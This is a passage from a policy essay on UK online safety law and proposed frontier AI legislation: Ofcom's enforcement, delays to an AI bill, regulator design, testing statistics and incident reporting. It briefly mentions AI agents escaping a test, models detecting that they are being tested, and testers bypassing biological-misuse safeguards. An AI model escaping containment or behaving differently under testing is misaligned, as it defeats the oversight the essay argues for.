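When peers began examining the Bill line by line in April 2023, they first debated an amendment from Wilf Stevenson, a Labour peer, to add a purpose clause, which had support from other parties. By then the Bill ran to more than 200 clauses, and its supporters worried that companies and judges would lose sight of what it was for. Ministers resisted at first, but in July they proposed their own clause, which became section 1 of the Act.

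Under Section 1 of the Act, the duties on companies "seek to secure" that services are "safe by design" and are designed and run to give children more protection than adults, protect free expression and privacy, and provide transparency and accountability. The clause mentions the concerns of every major group in the debate, which helps explain why it passed easily.

The clause does not create a duty, so Ofcom cannot fine a company for running a service that is unsafe by design. A judge can use it to interpret the Act's duties, but most of those still concern illegal content and content harmful to children. Kidron had proposed an amendment to cover harm to children from a service's features, regardless of content, and peers defeated the government to pass it. The Commons removed it in September and substituted milder wording.

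Peers had therefore secured the principle but lost much of the provision that would have enforced it. The same could easily happen with an AI bill, because ministers can readily accept phrases such as "human control" if no duty depends on them. Peers negotiating over such a bill should ask for the duty before the statement of purpose.

### What the delays cost

Seven people ran the department responsible for online safety between the Green Paper and Royal Assent, not counting a temporary replacement during Donelan's maternity leave. The UK had four prime ministers in the same period. New ministers had to learn a complicated policy, and some of them reversed their predecessors' decisions.

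The worst interruption came in 2022. MPs began the Bill's report stage on 12 July, five days after Boris Johnson announced his resignation, and ministers then postponed the rest. Rishi Sunak's new government postponed it again in October. MPs resumed on 5 December, after a pause that took up about a quarter of the Bill's time in Parliament.

The joint committee's scrutiny of the draft Bill was a much better use of time than the later wait for the Conservative Party to settle its leadership, which took about as long. The committee took oral evidence from September to November 2021 and reported in December. If Parliament had passed the draft unchanged, the law would not have covered scam adverts or commercial pornography sites.

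The one useful result of the pause was that Donelan dropped the adult duties. Ministers could have dropped them much earlier, since two committees had objected by the end of 2021. The coroner's findings on Molly Russell, which strengthened the case for protecting children, also came out during the pause, but only by coincidence.

*Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments* analysed the debates over age checks and scam adverts and found that companies, campaigners and government never fully agreed on who should be responsible for preventing harm. More hearings would not have produced agreement, so Parliament had to decide. Ministers preparing an AI bill should expect the same disagreement and should set an end date for the consultation before it starts.

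### Labour's missing AI bill

In opposition, Labour criticised the Conservatives for moving too slowly on AI. Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI.

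Labour won the election in July 2024. In the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the new government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But none of the roughly 40 bills listed alongside the speech was about AI.

That November, Kyle, now Technology Secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The bill was then repeatedly delayed. By June 2025 he was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and ministers did not expect to introduce it until the next parliamentary session, at least a year later. Adding copyright brought one of the most bitter disputes in technology policy into the bill. The Online Safety Bill had grown in a similar way, but the government had at least published a draft of that bill.

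According to Ritchie and colleagues, one possible reason for the delay was fear of losing investment from overseas companies, particularly American ones, that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that ministers should approach them with "a sense of humility".

The plan to require testing before release reportedly lapsed while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. The government has since abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which drafted the plan. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for online safety. As a result, the officials who know most about what went wrong with the Online Safety Act work in a different department from the AI minister.

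Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in 2026, and his ministers kept their options open that autumn. In September a government spokesperson accepted that existing rules might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). That month Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask about his plans. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

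Days later Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does not stop a model trained abroad from harming people in the UK.

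By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. He told MPs the same day that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. This was a good argument for a testing law, but he announced narrower measures. The government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

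### Burnham's four principles

Burnham set out the government's current position on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. In a letter the day before, AISI warned that AI could outpace human oversight, that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham could also cite a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, as there was evidence that AI had helped the hackers break in.

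He proposed four principles, which appear in the transcript published by Byrne:

- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
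- **AI for good:** developers should get the most benefit from the technology while keeping it out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. The first three correspond to gaps the committee had identified, but each would need a legal power behind it: to halt a system, demand incident reports, and enter a company and examine its models. The fourth is harder to turn into law. Burnham said developers should focus on concentrating models "in the hands of good actors", which seems hard to do while publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. He did not say whether he wanted to restrict open models.

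The political journalist Khan responded that "Principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). Burnham plans to seek international agreement before a domestic bill. Business Quarter reports that he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. He told MPs that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will publish technical proposals before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

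This order has serious arguments in its favour. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so a British law would reach them mainly when they sell to British customers. Companies would also find one set of international rules easier to follow than a different set in every country. Burnham may have some goodwill in the industry, too. He said people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about the pace of development and wanted governments to intervene.

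Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the UK can lead on AI guardrails through the G20 only if the US and China take part. Even if they do, any G20 compact would probably be a political promise, which a British regulator could not enforce against a company until Parliament had passed a law. The government will need that law whether the negotiations succeed or fail, so there is little reason to wait for the result before drafting it.

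### Who would vote for an AI bill

Parents who campaigned for the Online Safety Bill could describe what had happened to their children. Frontier AI has no comparable group. People affected by the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may never know they were affected, and the victims of a future catastrophe cannot campaign beforehand. Some families blame chatbots for a relative's death, but their demands mostly concern how chatbots treat vulnerable users, which a law on severe risks might not cover. Campaigners for a frontier bill therefore have to rely on forecasts and test results, which MPs can dismiss more easily than a bereaved parent's testimony.

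The bill's supporters have some powerful allies. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent experts test their models before release (Constantin 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She warned that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons and help people attack the cryptography the economy depends on. In October, MI5 had opened a centre to study AI threats. Ministers listen to the security agencies, and MPs who distrust campaigners may trust the agencies.

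Metreweli was making a request to companies, though, and serving intelligence chiefs do not publicly lobby for bills. One day later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory, partly because he feared that Britain could lose access to foreign models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because MI6 wants the tests and Reynolds objects to requiring them by law, but a company that refuses Metreweli's request will face no penalty.

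Some developers also want legislation. Business Quarter reports that OpenAI supports binding UK requirements for the few organisations building the most capable models. Ministers should welcome this and get the details in writing, because companies often support the idea of a law and then object to the clauses that would burden them. Zuckerberg called for internet rules in 2019, but Facebook's owner later fought parts of the Online Safety Bill. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

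The support in Parliament crosses party lines. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In its report, the committee makes an economic case that MPs who dislike regulation might accept. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it. A narrow bill would also avoid most of the arguments about lawful speech that united Conservatives against the adult duties.

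Backbenchers would find it hard to repeat the revolt of January 2023. With the majority of 174 that Labour won in 2024, 88 of its MPs would have to vote with every other party to defeat the government, compared with about 35 Conservatives in 2023. More than 120 Labour MPs did sign an amendment against cuts to disability benefits in 2025, but they had a government bill to oppose. Backbenchers cannot make ministers introduce a bill, and their own bills rarely get enough time without the government's help. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a bill to create an AI authority through the Lords in 2024, but it fell when Sunak called the election.

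The two campaigns differ most in their relationship with ministers. The government sponsored the Online Safety Bill from 2019, so supporters could concentrate on improving it. Supporters of an AI law still have to persuade the government to act. If ministers introduce a bill, the House of Lords should be less of an obstacle, because by convention peers do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, though they could still amend it heavily.

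### Choosing how to legislate

The government could publish a draft for a committee to examine and then introduce a full bill. It could instead introduce a short bill containing only the most urgent powers, or add clauses to a bill that Parliament is already considering. Recent laws give some idea of how long each route takes.

| Method | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, then full bill | Online Safety Act 2023 | 29 months from draft to Royal Assent |
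| Draft, then full bill | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Nearly 13 months from draft to Royal Assent |
| Short emergency bill | Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 | 3 days from introduction to Royal Assent |
| Amendment to an existing bill | Chatbot powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Under 3 months from promise to Royal Assent |

A full bill with draft scrutiny would produce the best text, but the next general election must take place by August 2029, and any bill Parliament has not passed by then will fall. At the Online Safety Bill's pace, a draft published in April 2027 would become law in September 2029. Waiting for the G20 summit leaves even less time. If ministers skipped the draft stage and introduced a bill in January 2028, two months after the summit, 19 months in Parliament would take it to August 2029.

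Amending an existing bill is quick, and ministers have already done it for chatbots and for the AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But the bill's subject limits what an amendment can cover. The cyber bill protects essential services, so it is a poor place for a general duty on developers to prevent mass casualties. Burnham accepts that it does not fully address the wider problems with AI, according to Business Quarter. MPs also get less time to examine late amendments, a complaint Smith made about the AI clause. Amendments are best kept for small additions to rules that Parliament has already debated.

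A short bill could give AISI or a new regulator the right to test models before release and to halt dangerous releases. It could also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The leading developers already provide some of this voluntarily, so they could adapt quickly. Parliament would not need 19 months to pass a bill that short, but it would need far more than three days.

The surveillance laws of 2014 and 2016 show both the danger of haste and a way to limit it. In July 2014 ministers rushed through an Act that let them make phone and internet companies keep customers' records. Two MPs, including David Davis, took the government to court, and a year later the High Court ruled the Act's central section unlawful. But Parliament had set the Act to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers had to bring back a full bill. They published a draft, a joint committee examined it, and Parliament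 passed the final version with a month to spare. The deadline seems to be why the bill passed in time, even though it was very controversial and the resulting Act was longer than the Online Safety Act.

The government should do something similar for AI. It could introduce a short bill in spring 2027, allow Parliament several months to examine it, and make its powers expire at the end of 2028. It could then publish a draft of the full bill in October 2027. The committee examining the draft could take account of whatever the G20 agreed the following month. If the bill moved at the same pace as the 2016 Act, it would become law in November 2028.

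Companies might lobby for the temporary powers to lapse without replacement. In 2016 ministers badly wanted to keep their surveillance powers, whereas a future government might be happy to return to voluntary testing. The short Act could let both Houses vote to extend the powers for one more year if the full bill was late, so that ministers who wanted to abandon the policy would at least have to do so publicly.

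## Enforcing the law and checking whether it works

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million in total. Two of the providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, gave these figures to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 October in a letter headed *Online Safety Act*. Some of the reasons so little has been paid would also apply to AI developers, but the main one would not.

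### Why most of the fines are unpaid

Ofcom aimed much of its early enforcement at small services that posed particular dangers, the vast majority of which are overseas. According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), nine of the companies it had fined by the end of June were outside the UK or did not state where they were based. Their fines totalled £6.1 million.

Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million for running pornography sites without robust age checks. Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* reports that the BBC traced the publishing platform behind the sites to an address in Belize, where many companies are registered without having an office. The BBC asked whether AVS knew about the fine.

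Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) sets out the steps for recovering the money:

1. Ofcom gives the company at least 28 days to pay.
2. If the company does not pay, Ofcom asks a UK court to confirm that the fine is a debt.
3. If the company has assets in the UK, bailiffs can seize and sell them.
4. If it has none, Ofcom must find the people behind the company and whatever they own abroad, often with the help of foreign police and private specialists.
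5. A court in that country must then agree to recognise the UK judgment.

The process usually breaks down at the last two steps. Some companies have deliberately registered where they have to disclose little about their owners. Foreign courts may also refuse to help. Most American states, for example, exclude fines from their laws on recognising foreign judgments. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 two months later for ignoring requests for information.

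A business disruption measure is often unavailable too, because the company must still be breaking its duties when Ofcom applies to the court. A company that blocks UK visitors or introduces proper age checks is no longer in breach, so Ofcom cannot get an order against it, even if it never pays the fine.

The payment figures understate how effective the Act has been, because a site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes most of them to harm. Some sites also change without being fined. In August Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reported that several sites dedicated to content harmful to children had blocked the UK or added age checks after its supervision teams contacted them. But a company that never expects to pay a fine has little reason to comply before Ofcom contacts it.

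Griffiths suggested several changes to the law:

- Ofcom could seek an order against a service that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, for example by letting UK visitors back in.
- Failure to pay a fine would be enough to justify an order.
- Ofcom could get an urgent interim order if it had grounds to suspect a breach and there was a risk of serious harm. At present it must show that a breach is likely, which takes about as much evidence as a full order.
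- The Act would state clearly that an order can extend to copies of a site without another hearing.
- Ofcom could require a company to take interim action in an urgent case without going to court first.

The change on unpaid fines is the easiest to defend, since the company can avoid an order by paying. Blocking a site on suspicion is riskier, because Ofcom might be wrong and the site might carry a lot of lawful speech. Parliament could reduce that risk by making interim orders lapse after a few weeks unless Ofcom proved its case.

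### How Ofcom prepared

Ofcom started work before the Bill received Royal Assent. It had regulated video-sharing platforms established in the UK, including TikTok, since November 2020 under an earlier law, so some of its staff already knew the industry. It began recruiting for online safety while Parliament was still debating the Bill, and by March 2023 it had spent about £56 million on preparations, according to the National Audit Office. As a result, it could publish its first proposed codes two weeks after the Bill became law.

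Ofcom has 450 online safety staff, but its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that it remains much smaller than the Financial Conduct Authority and needs more resources, particularly to enforce the planned social media ban for under-16s. That week, Ofcom's head of legal was one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X in court. Cheshire saw this as a sign that the companies were taking Ofcom seriously, but it also shows how much they can spend on resisting a decision.

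Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) explains that, under the Act, Ofcom recovers its online safety costs by charging fees to providers whose qualifying worldwide revenue is above a threshold. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way. AISI's annual budget is £80 million, according to Business Quarter. Split equally between five developers, that would be £16 million each, a small amount for companies that spend billions on data centres.

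### What children still see

The Act has had its clearest effect on pornography. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that the UK's ten most popular pornography sites, and most of the top 100, now check visitors' ages. Across a sample of 32 online services, companies completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

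Ofcom has found less change in children's overall exposure to harmful content. Its *Children's online experiences research report* (May 2026) compares two waves of the Children's Online Safety Tracker survey. Ofcom ran the first wave in March and April 2025, before the children's duties began that July, and the second in November and December. The report also draws on a study that measured children's online activity directly, and on other research on children aged 8 to 17 and their parents.

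Before the duties began, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had encountered harmful content, according to MLex's *Large share of UK teens saw harmful content online* (2025). CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reported a figure of 73% over a four-week period afterwards. This rise is too small to show that the Act made things worse. If each survey wave had questioned 1,000 children, for example, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to about four percentage points.

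In October Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports that section 63 of the Act requires at least every three years. The report found no significant change in the proportion of children encountering harmful content over the first nine months the duties were in force, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

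The survey is a reasonable way to find out what children remember seeing, but it is weak evidence of the law's effect. It had only one wave before the duties took effect, so it cannot show whether exposure was already rising. It also had no comparison group of similar children in a country without such a law. After a year of publicity about online safety, children may also have become better at recognising harmful content or more willing to report it.

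### Four explanations for the lack of change

The result could mean that the duties are too weak, Ofcom is too cautious, the harms are growing, or the survey came too early. These explanations imply different future results, so later evidence should help distinguish them.

The case for "too early" is the easiest to support with figures. Lewis Silkin reports that among children whom a service asked to verify their age, the proportion who faced a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. Most of these children therefore still did not face one when Ofcom ran its second wave, and a platform cannot reliably protect children if it does not know which users are children. Lorna Woods told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the codes had taken time to arrive and that enforcement was only beginning. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai,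 2026) found some evidence of positive change a year after the codes took effect.

Jeremy Wright blamed both growing harms and a cautious regulator. The claim about growing harms would be easier to believe if exposure had risen faster in similar countries without such a law. Ofcom's dealings with the biggest platforms give some support to the claim about caution. CARE reports that neither TikTok nor YouTube committed to significant changes to reduce the harmful content children see. Both companies said their feeds were already safe, and Ofcom disagreed.

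Ofcom's code already recommends that platforms with a medium or high risk of showing children harmful content keep the worst of it out of children's feeds. Ofcom therefore has a specific measure to enforce, and the duty is not obviously too weak in this area. If Ofcom enforces the measure and TikTok convinces a court that the Act does not require the change, the critics of the Act's design will have been right.

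Slow implementation is the best explanation for now, and Ofcom caused part of the delay. But this explanation will become less convincing with each survey. If most children face effective age checks by 2028 and about 70% of them still see harmful content, supporters of the Act will struggle to argue that it needs more time.

### Fining an AI developer

The leading AI developers are more like Meta than AVS Group. Most are foreign, but they are few and rich, and several have a substantial presence in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also have offices. A court could seize their assets or question their managers more easily than it could those of a company in Belize, such as AVS Group.

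Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay their fines. The earlier rules on video-sharing provide some evidence for this. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving the regulator inaccurate information about parental controls, and TikTok accepted the finding and settled. But that was a tiny sum for TikTok, and a company facing a fine of billions has a much stronger reason to appeal. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google kept appealing until the EU's highest court rejected its final appeal in 2024.

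The Online Safety Act's maximum fine would also work badly for some AI companies, because it depends on revenue. A well-funded start-up with no revenue would face a maximum of £18 million, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An AI law could add an alternative maximum, such as 10% of the group's annual spending on AI development, so that the maximum rose with the scale of the work.

A Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and has no British assets would be as hard to fine as the pornography companies. The regulator could act against British companies that host its models or build products on them, but that would do little to stop an attacker who runs a model on their own computer.

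Fines also come too late for the gravest harms. Paying a fine after a disaster doesn't undo the damage, so the threat of one has to change a company's behaviour beforehand. That threat works best when it is attached to requirements the regulator can check early, such as running tests and handing over the results.

### Withdrawn models and the access argument

Ofcom's most powerful sanction, cutting a service off from UK users, would suit AI badly. When Ofcom blocks a pornography site, its visitors can find similar material elsewhere. If a regulator blocked a leading AI model, hospitals, software companies and the teams defending banks from hackers might lose a tool they used every day. Criminals abroad could still use the model against British targets. Developers would know this and might doubt that the regulator would ever block a model.

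A developer could also avoid the rules by withdrawing a model from the UK. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, used this risk to argue against legislation. He told the BBC that it "would be counterproductive" if a legal step made Britain lose access to frontier models (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He added that no country could pass such a law on its own, because US developers build the most advanced models first and Chinese developers follow.

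The best evidence on this comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each release reached the UK and the EU at the same time as the US and, if not, used public sources to work out the likely reason.

| Finding | UK | EU |
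|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15% | About 26% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | None | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

These figures give Reynolds some support. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, so companies do hold products back when they are unsure of the law. But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. It attributed the gap between the UK and the EU to the EU's tougher enforcement of data protection law and slower clarification of how the rules apply to AI. Delays also became less common over time, possibly because regulators had explained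 what they wanted.

This evidence cannot settle how companies would react to a strict frontier law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A duty to withhold dangerous models would also delay some releases on purpose, whereas a data protection rule delays them only as a side effect.

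Britain can lose access to frontier models without passing any law. GovAI noted that US export controls had led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos, and suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. Ministers might reply that a British statute would make such restrictions more likely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the American government has actively opposed its own states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. It might be no more receptive to a British law.

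The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already pointed out in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that a company will act when AISI's assessment differs from its own. The committee's economic argument for regulation, that AI adoption depends on trust, also answers Reynolds. It thinks Britain could make money by selling AI testing and assurance abroad.

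The point about voluntary access is the stronger part of this answer. Millions of people in Britain already use AI without a safety law, so a lack of trust has not stopped them, though it may matter more to a hospital deciding whether to use a model for treatment advice. The arrangement ministers are defending could end whenever a developer or the US government chooses.

Drafters can make withdrawal less likely by applying the duties to any developer with significant business in the UK, whether or not it launches a particular model there. A developer could then avoid the duties only by giving up its UK business altogether. The law could also let companies reuse test results prepared for the EU or the US if those results met British requirements. The regulator should have to publish its decision within a fixed number of days, because companies can plan around a known delay more easily than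 an open-ended one.

### Who should be able to stop a release

AISI is the obvious candidate to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because it already tests the models. ControlAI proposes making it an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute instead wanted Parliament to establish AISI in law as an independent technical body, comparable to the National Physical Laboratory, without regulatory powers. Companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a neutral expert, and the think tank feared that regulatory powers would damage that trust. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

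ControlAI's plan would be quicker and make better use of scarce specialists. A second body would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, competing with companies that pay far more. It would also have to wait for AISI's findings before it could act.

But a combined body might have to judge its own mistakes. If AISI tested a model, found nothing wrong and let the company release it, and someone then used the model to attack a hospital, AISI would be investigating a failure that was partly its own. British aviation avoids this by separating regulation from investigation. The Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules, while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash. The Branch has no power to punish anyone, so pilots and engineers can speak to its investigators more freely.

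The institute's worry about trust would matter less if the law gave AISI a right to test models, because AISI would no longer depend on invitations from companies. The worry would still matter somewhat, because a legal power to obtain a model cannot make the company's engineers volunteer their concerns about it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give enforcement to the single regulator it wants for all AI, which Woollacott (2026) describes as an oversight body "with teeth" in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A single regulator would help people who do not know where to complain. But managers tend to assign staff to the most frequent work, so frontier safety could be neglected, as it could be at Ofcom, which already regulates services ranging from post to television. Cases about recruitment software and facial recognition would arrive every day, while a dangerous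 model might appear once a year.

A small, separate frontier regulator is the better choice, with AISI carrying out the tests and advising it. The regulator should be able to stop a release without going to court first. Workplace safety inspectors already have a similar power. If they believe an activity risks serious personal injury, they can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal but normally has to stop work in the meantime.

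An AI Act could require developers to notify the regulator 30 days before releasing a covered model and to send their test results. The regulator could then issue a notice if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a danger named in the Act. Ofcom's trouble with interim orders is a reason to keep that threshold lower than the one for a final decision. The notice could lapse after 30 days unless a court or specialist tribunal extended it, so that a company would not lose months of sales to an unproven suspicion. The regulator should also be able to issue the notice for a model that a company uses only internally.

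Setting up a regulator takes time, so Parliament created Ofcom in 2002 through a short Act that gave it almost nothing to do except prepare. A second Act gave Ofcom its main functions in 2003, and by the end of that year it had taken over from five older regulators. Ministers could create the AI regulator in the same way while Parliament debated its duties. The Tony Blair Institute raised the possibility of giving ministers interim powers until a regulator was ready. A minister could use a stop notice before the regulator was set up, but would also have to deal with complaints from foreign governments, so any such power should pass to the regulator on a fixed date.

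### Measuring a harm that rarely happens

Ofcom can survey children because most of them have seen harmful content. An AI regulator could not survey the victims of AI disasters this way, so it would have to measure things that come before the harm.

Testing can provide some of the missing numbers. If testers make many independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, statisticians can put an upper limit on the true success rate with a simple approximation:

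highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts

After 3,000 failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed. That may not be good enough, since a popular model might face a million of these attempts a year, and up to 1,000 could still succeed. The calculation also assumes that the testers behave like real attackers, who learn from each failure and share what works. The result means little if the model can detect that it is being tested.

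Another useful measure is how long experts take to defeat a safeguard. AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A regulator could publish this time for every covered model. No single measure would be enough, because each can mislead differently.

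| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks in tests | Whether safeguards are getting stronger | Companies may prepare for the test |
| Time experts need to defeat a safeguard | How much skill and patience misuse takes | One published trick can reduce it to minutes |
| Serious incidents and near misses | Where controls fail in practice | Better reporting makes things look worse |
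| Time taken to fix a known weakness | Whether companies act on what they learn | Companies may fix the easy problems first |
| Dangerous abilities found only after release | How much testing misses | Outsiders may not look for them |

The regulator should start collecting these figures well before the duties begin, so that it has more to compare with than Ofcom, which had only one early wave of data. AISI already tests the leading models and could publish two or three years of results as a baseline. Companies would also release some models in the US before British rules applied to them, which would give researchers another comparison.

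### Incident reports

Workplace law again offers a model for making developers report incidents. British employers must report deaths and serious injuries, but also "dangerous occurrences" such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to report the agents that escaped a test in July even if they had never reached Hugging Face.

Deadlines for reporting incidents should depend on how severe the incident is. Under the EU's code of practice, a company should send a first report within two days if its model may have contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The first report can be short, because the company will rarely understand what happened by then. It can send a fuller account once it has investigated.

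Companies will report more honestly if they are punished mainly for hiding incidents. A developer that promptly reported a near miss could be protected from a fine for that incident unless the developer had been reckless, while one that concealed a near miss would face the maximum fine. The regulator could then share the lessons with other developers, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

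A rise in reports might mean that there were more incidents or that developers were reporting them more honestly. The regulator could estimate how many incidents it was missing by comparing two independent lists, much as ecologists compare two catches to estimate a fish population. Suppose developers reported 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers found 30, and 20 appeared on both lists. The developers would have reported two-thirds of the incidents that the researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 60, including ten on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both lists tended to contain the same well-publicised cases, but it would still be more informative than a simple count of reports.

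### Review dates and expiry clauses

Section 178 of the Online Safety Act requires ministers to review the whole framework, but gives them up to five years after the main duties are fully in force. An AI law would need to be reviewed sooner, and the first review should start 18 months after its duties begin. The law should name the measures the review must cover, so that ministers cannot choose the flattering ones afterwards. Events such as a serious incident, or a warning from AISI that its tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, could trigger an earlier review.

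A review has little force if ministers can ignore it. The Act could require them to respond within three months and give Parliament a vote on the response. An independent reviewer with access to secret material would also help, because much of the evidence about frontier models would be too sensitive to publish. The UK has had a reviewer with this access for its terrorism laws since the 1970s, with a duty to report regularly to Parliament.

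An expiry clause is stronger because the law lapses unless Parliament acts. The legislation governing the armed forces works this way, so Parliament has to pass a new Act every five years to renew it. But renewal can become a formality. The Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit, and the Commons had to decide every six months whether to keep its temporary powers. MPs renewed them each time after a short debate, and in October 2021 they did so without a formal vote.

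The choice between a review clause and an expiry clause depends on who should benefit if Parliament does nothing. Under a review clause the law stays in force, while under an expiry clause companies no longer have to follow it. Expiry therefore suits hurried measures such as the cyber security bill's AI clause. Applying it to the basic duties to test models and report incidents would be a mistake, because those duties could lapse simply because Parliament ran out of time to renew them, just as models were becoming more dangerous.
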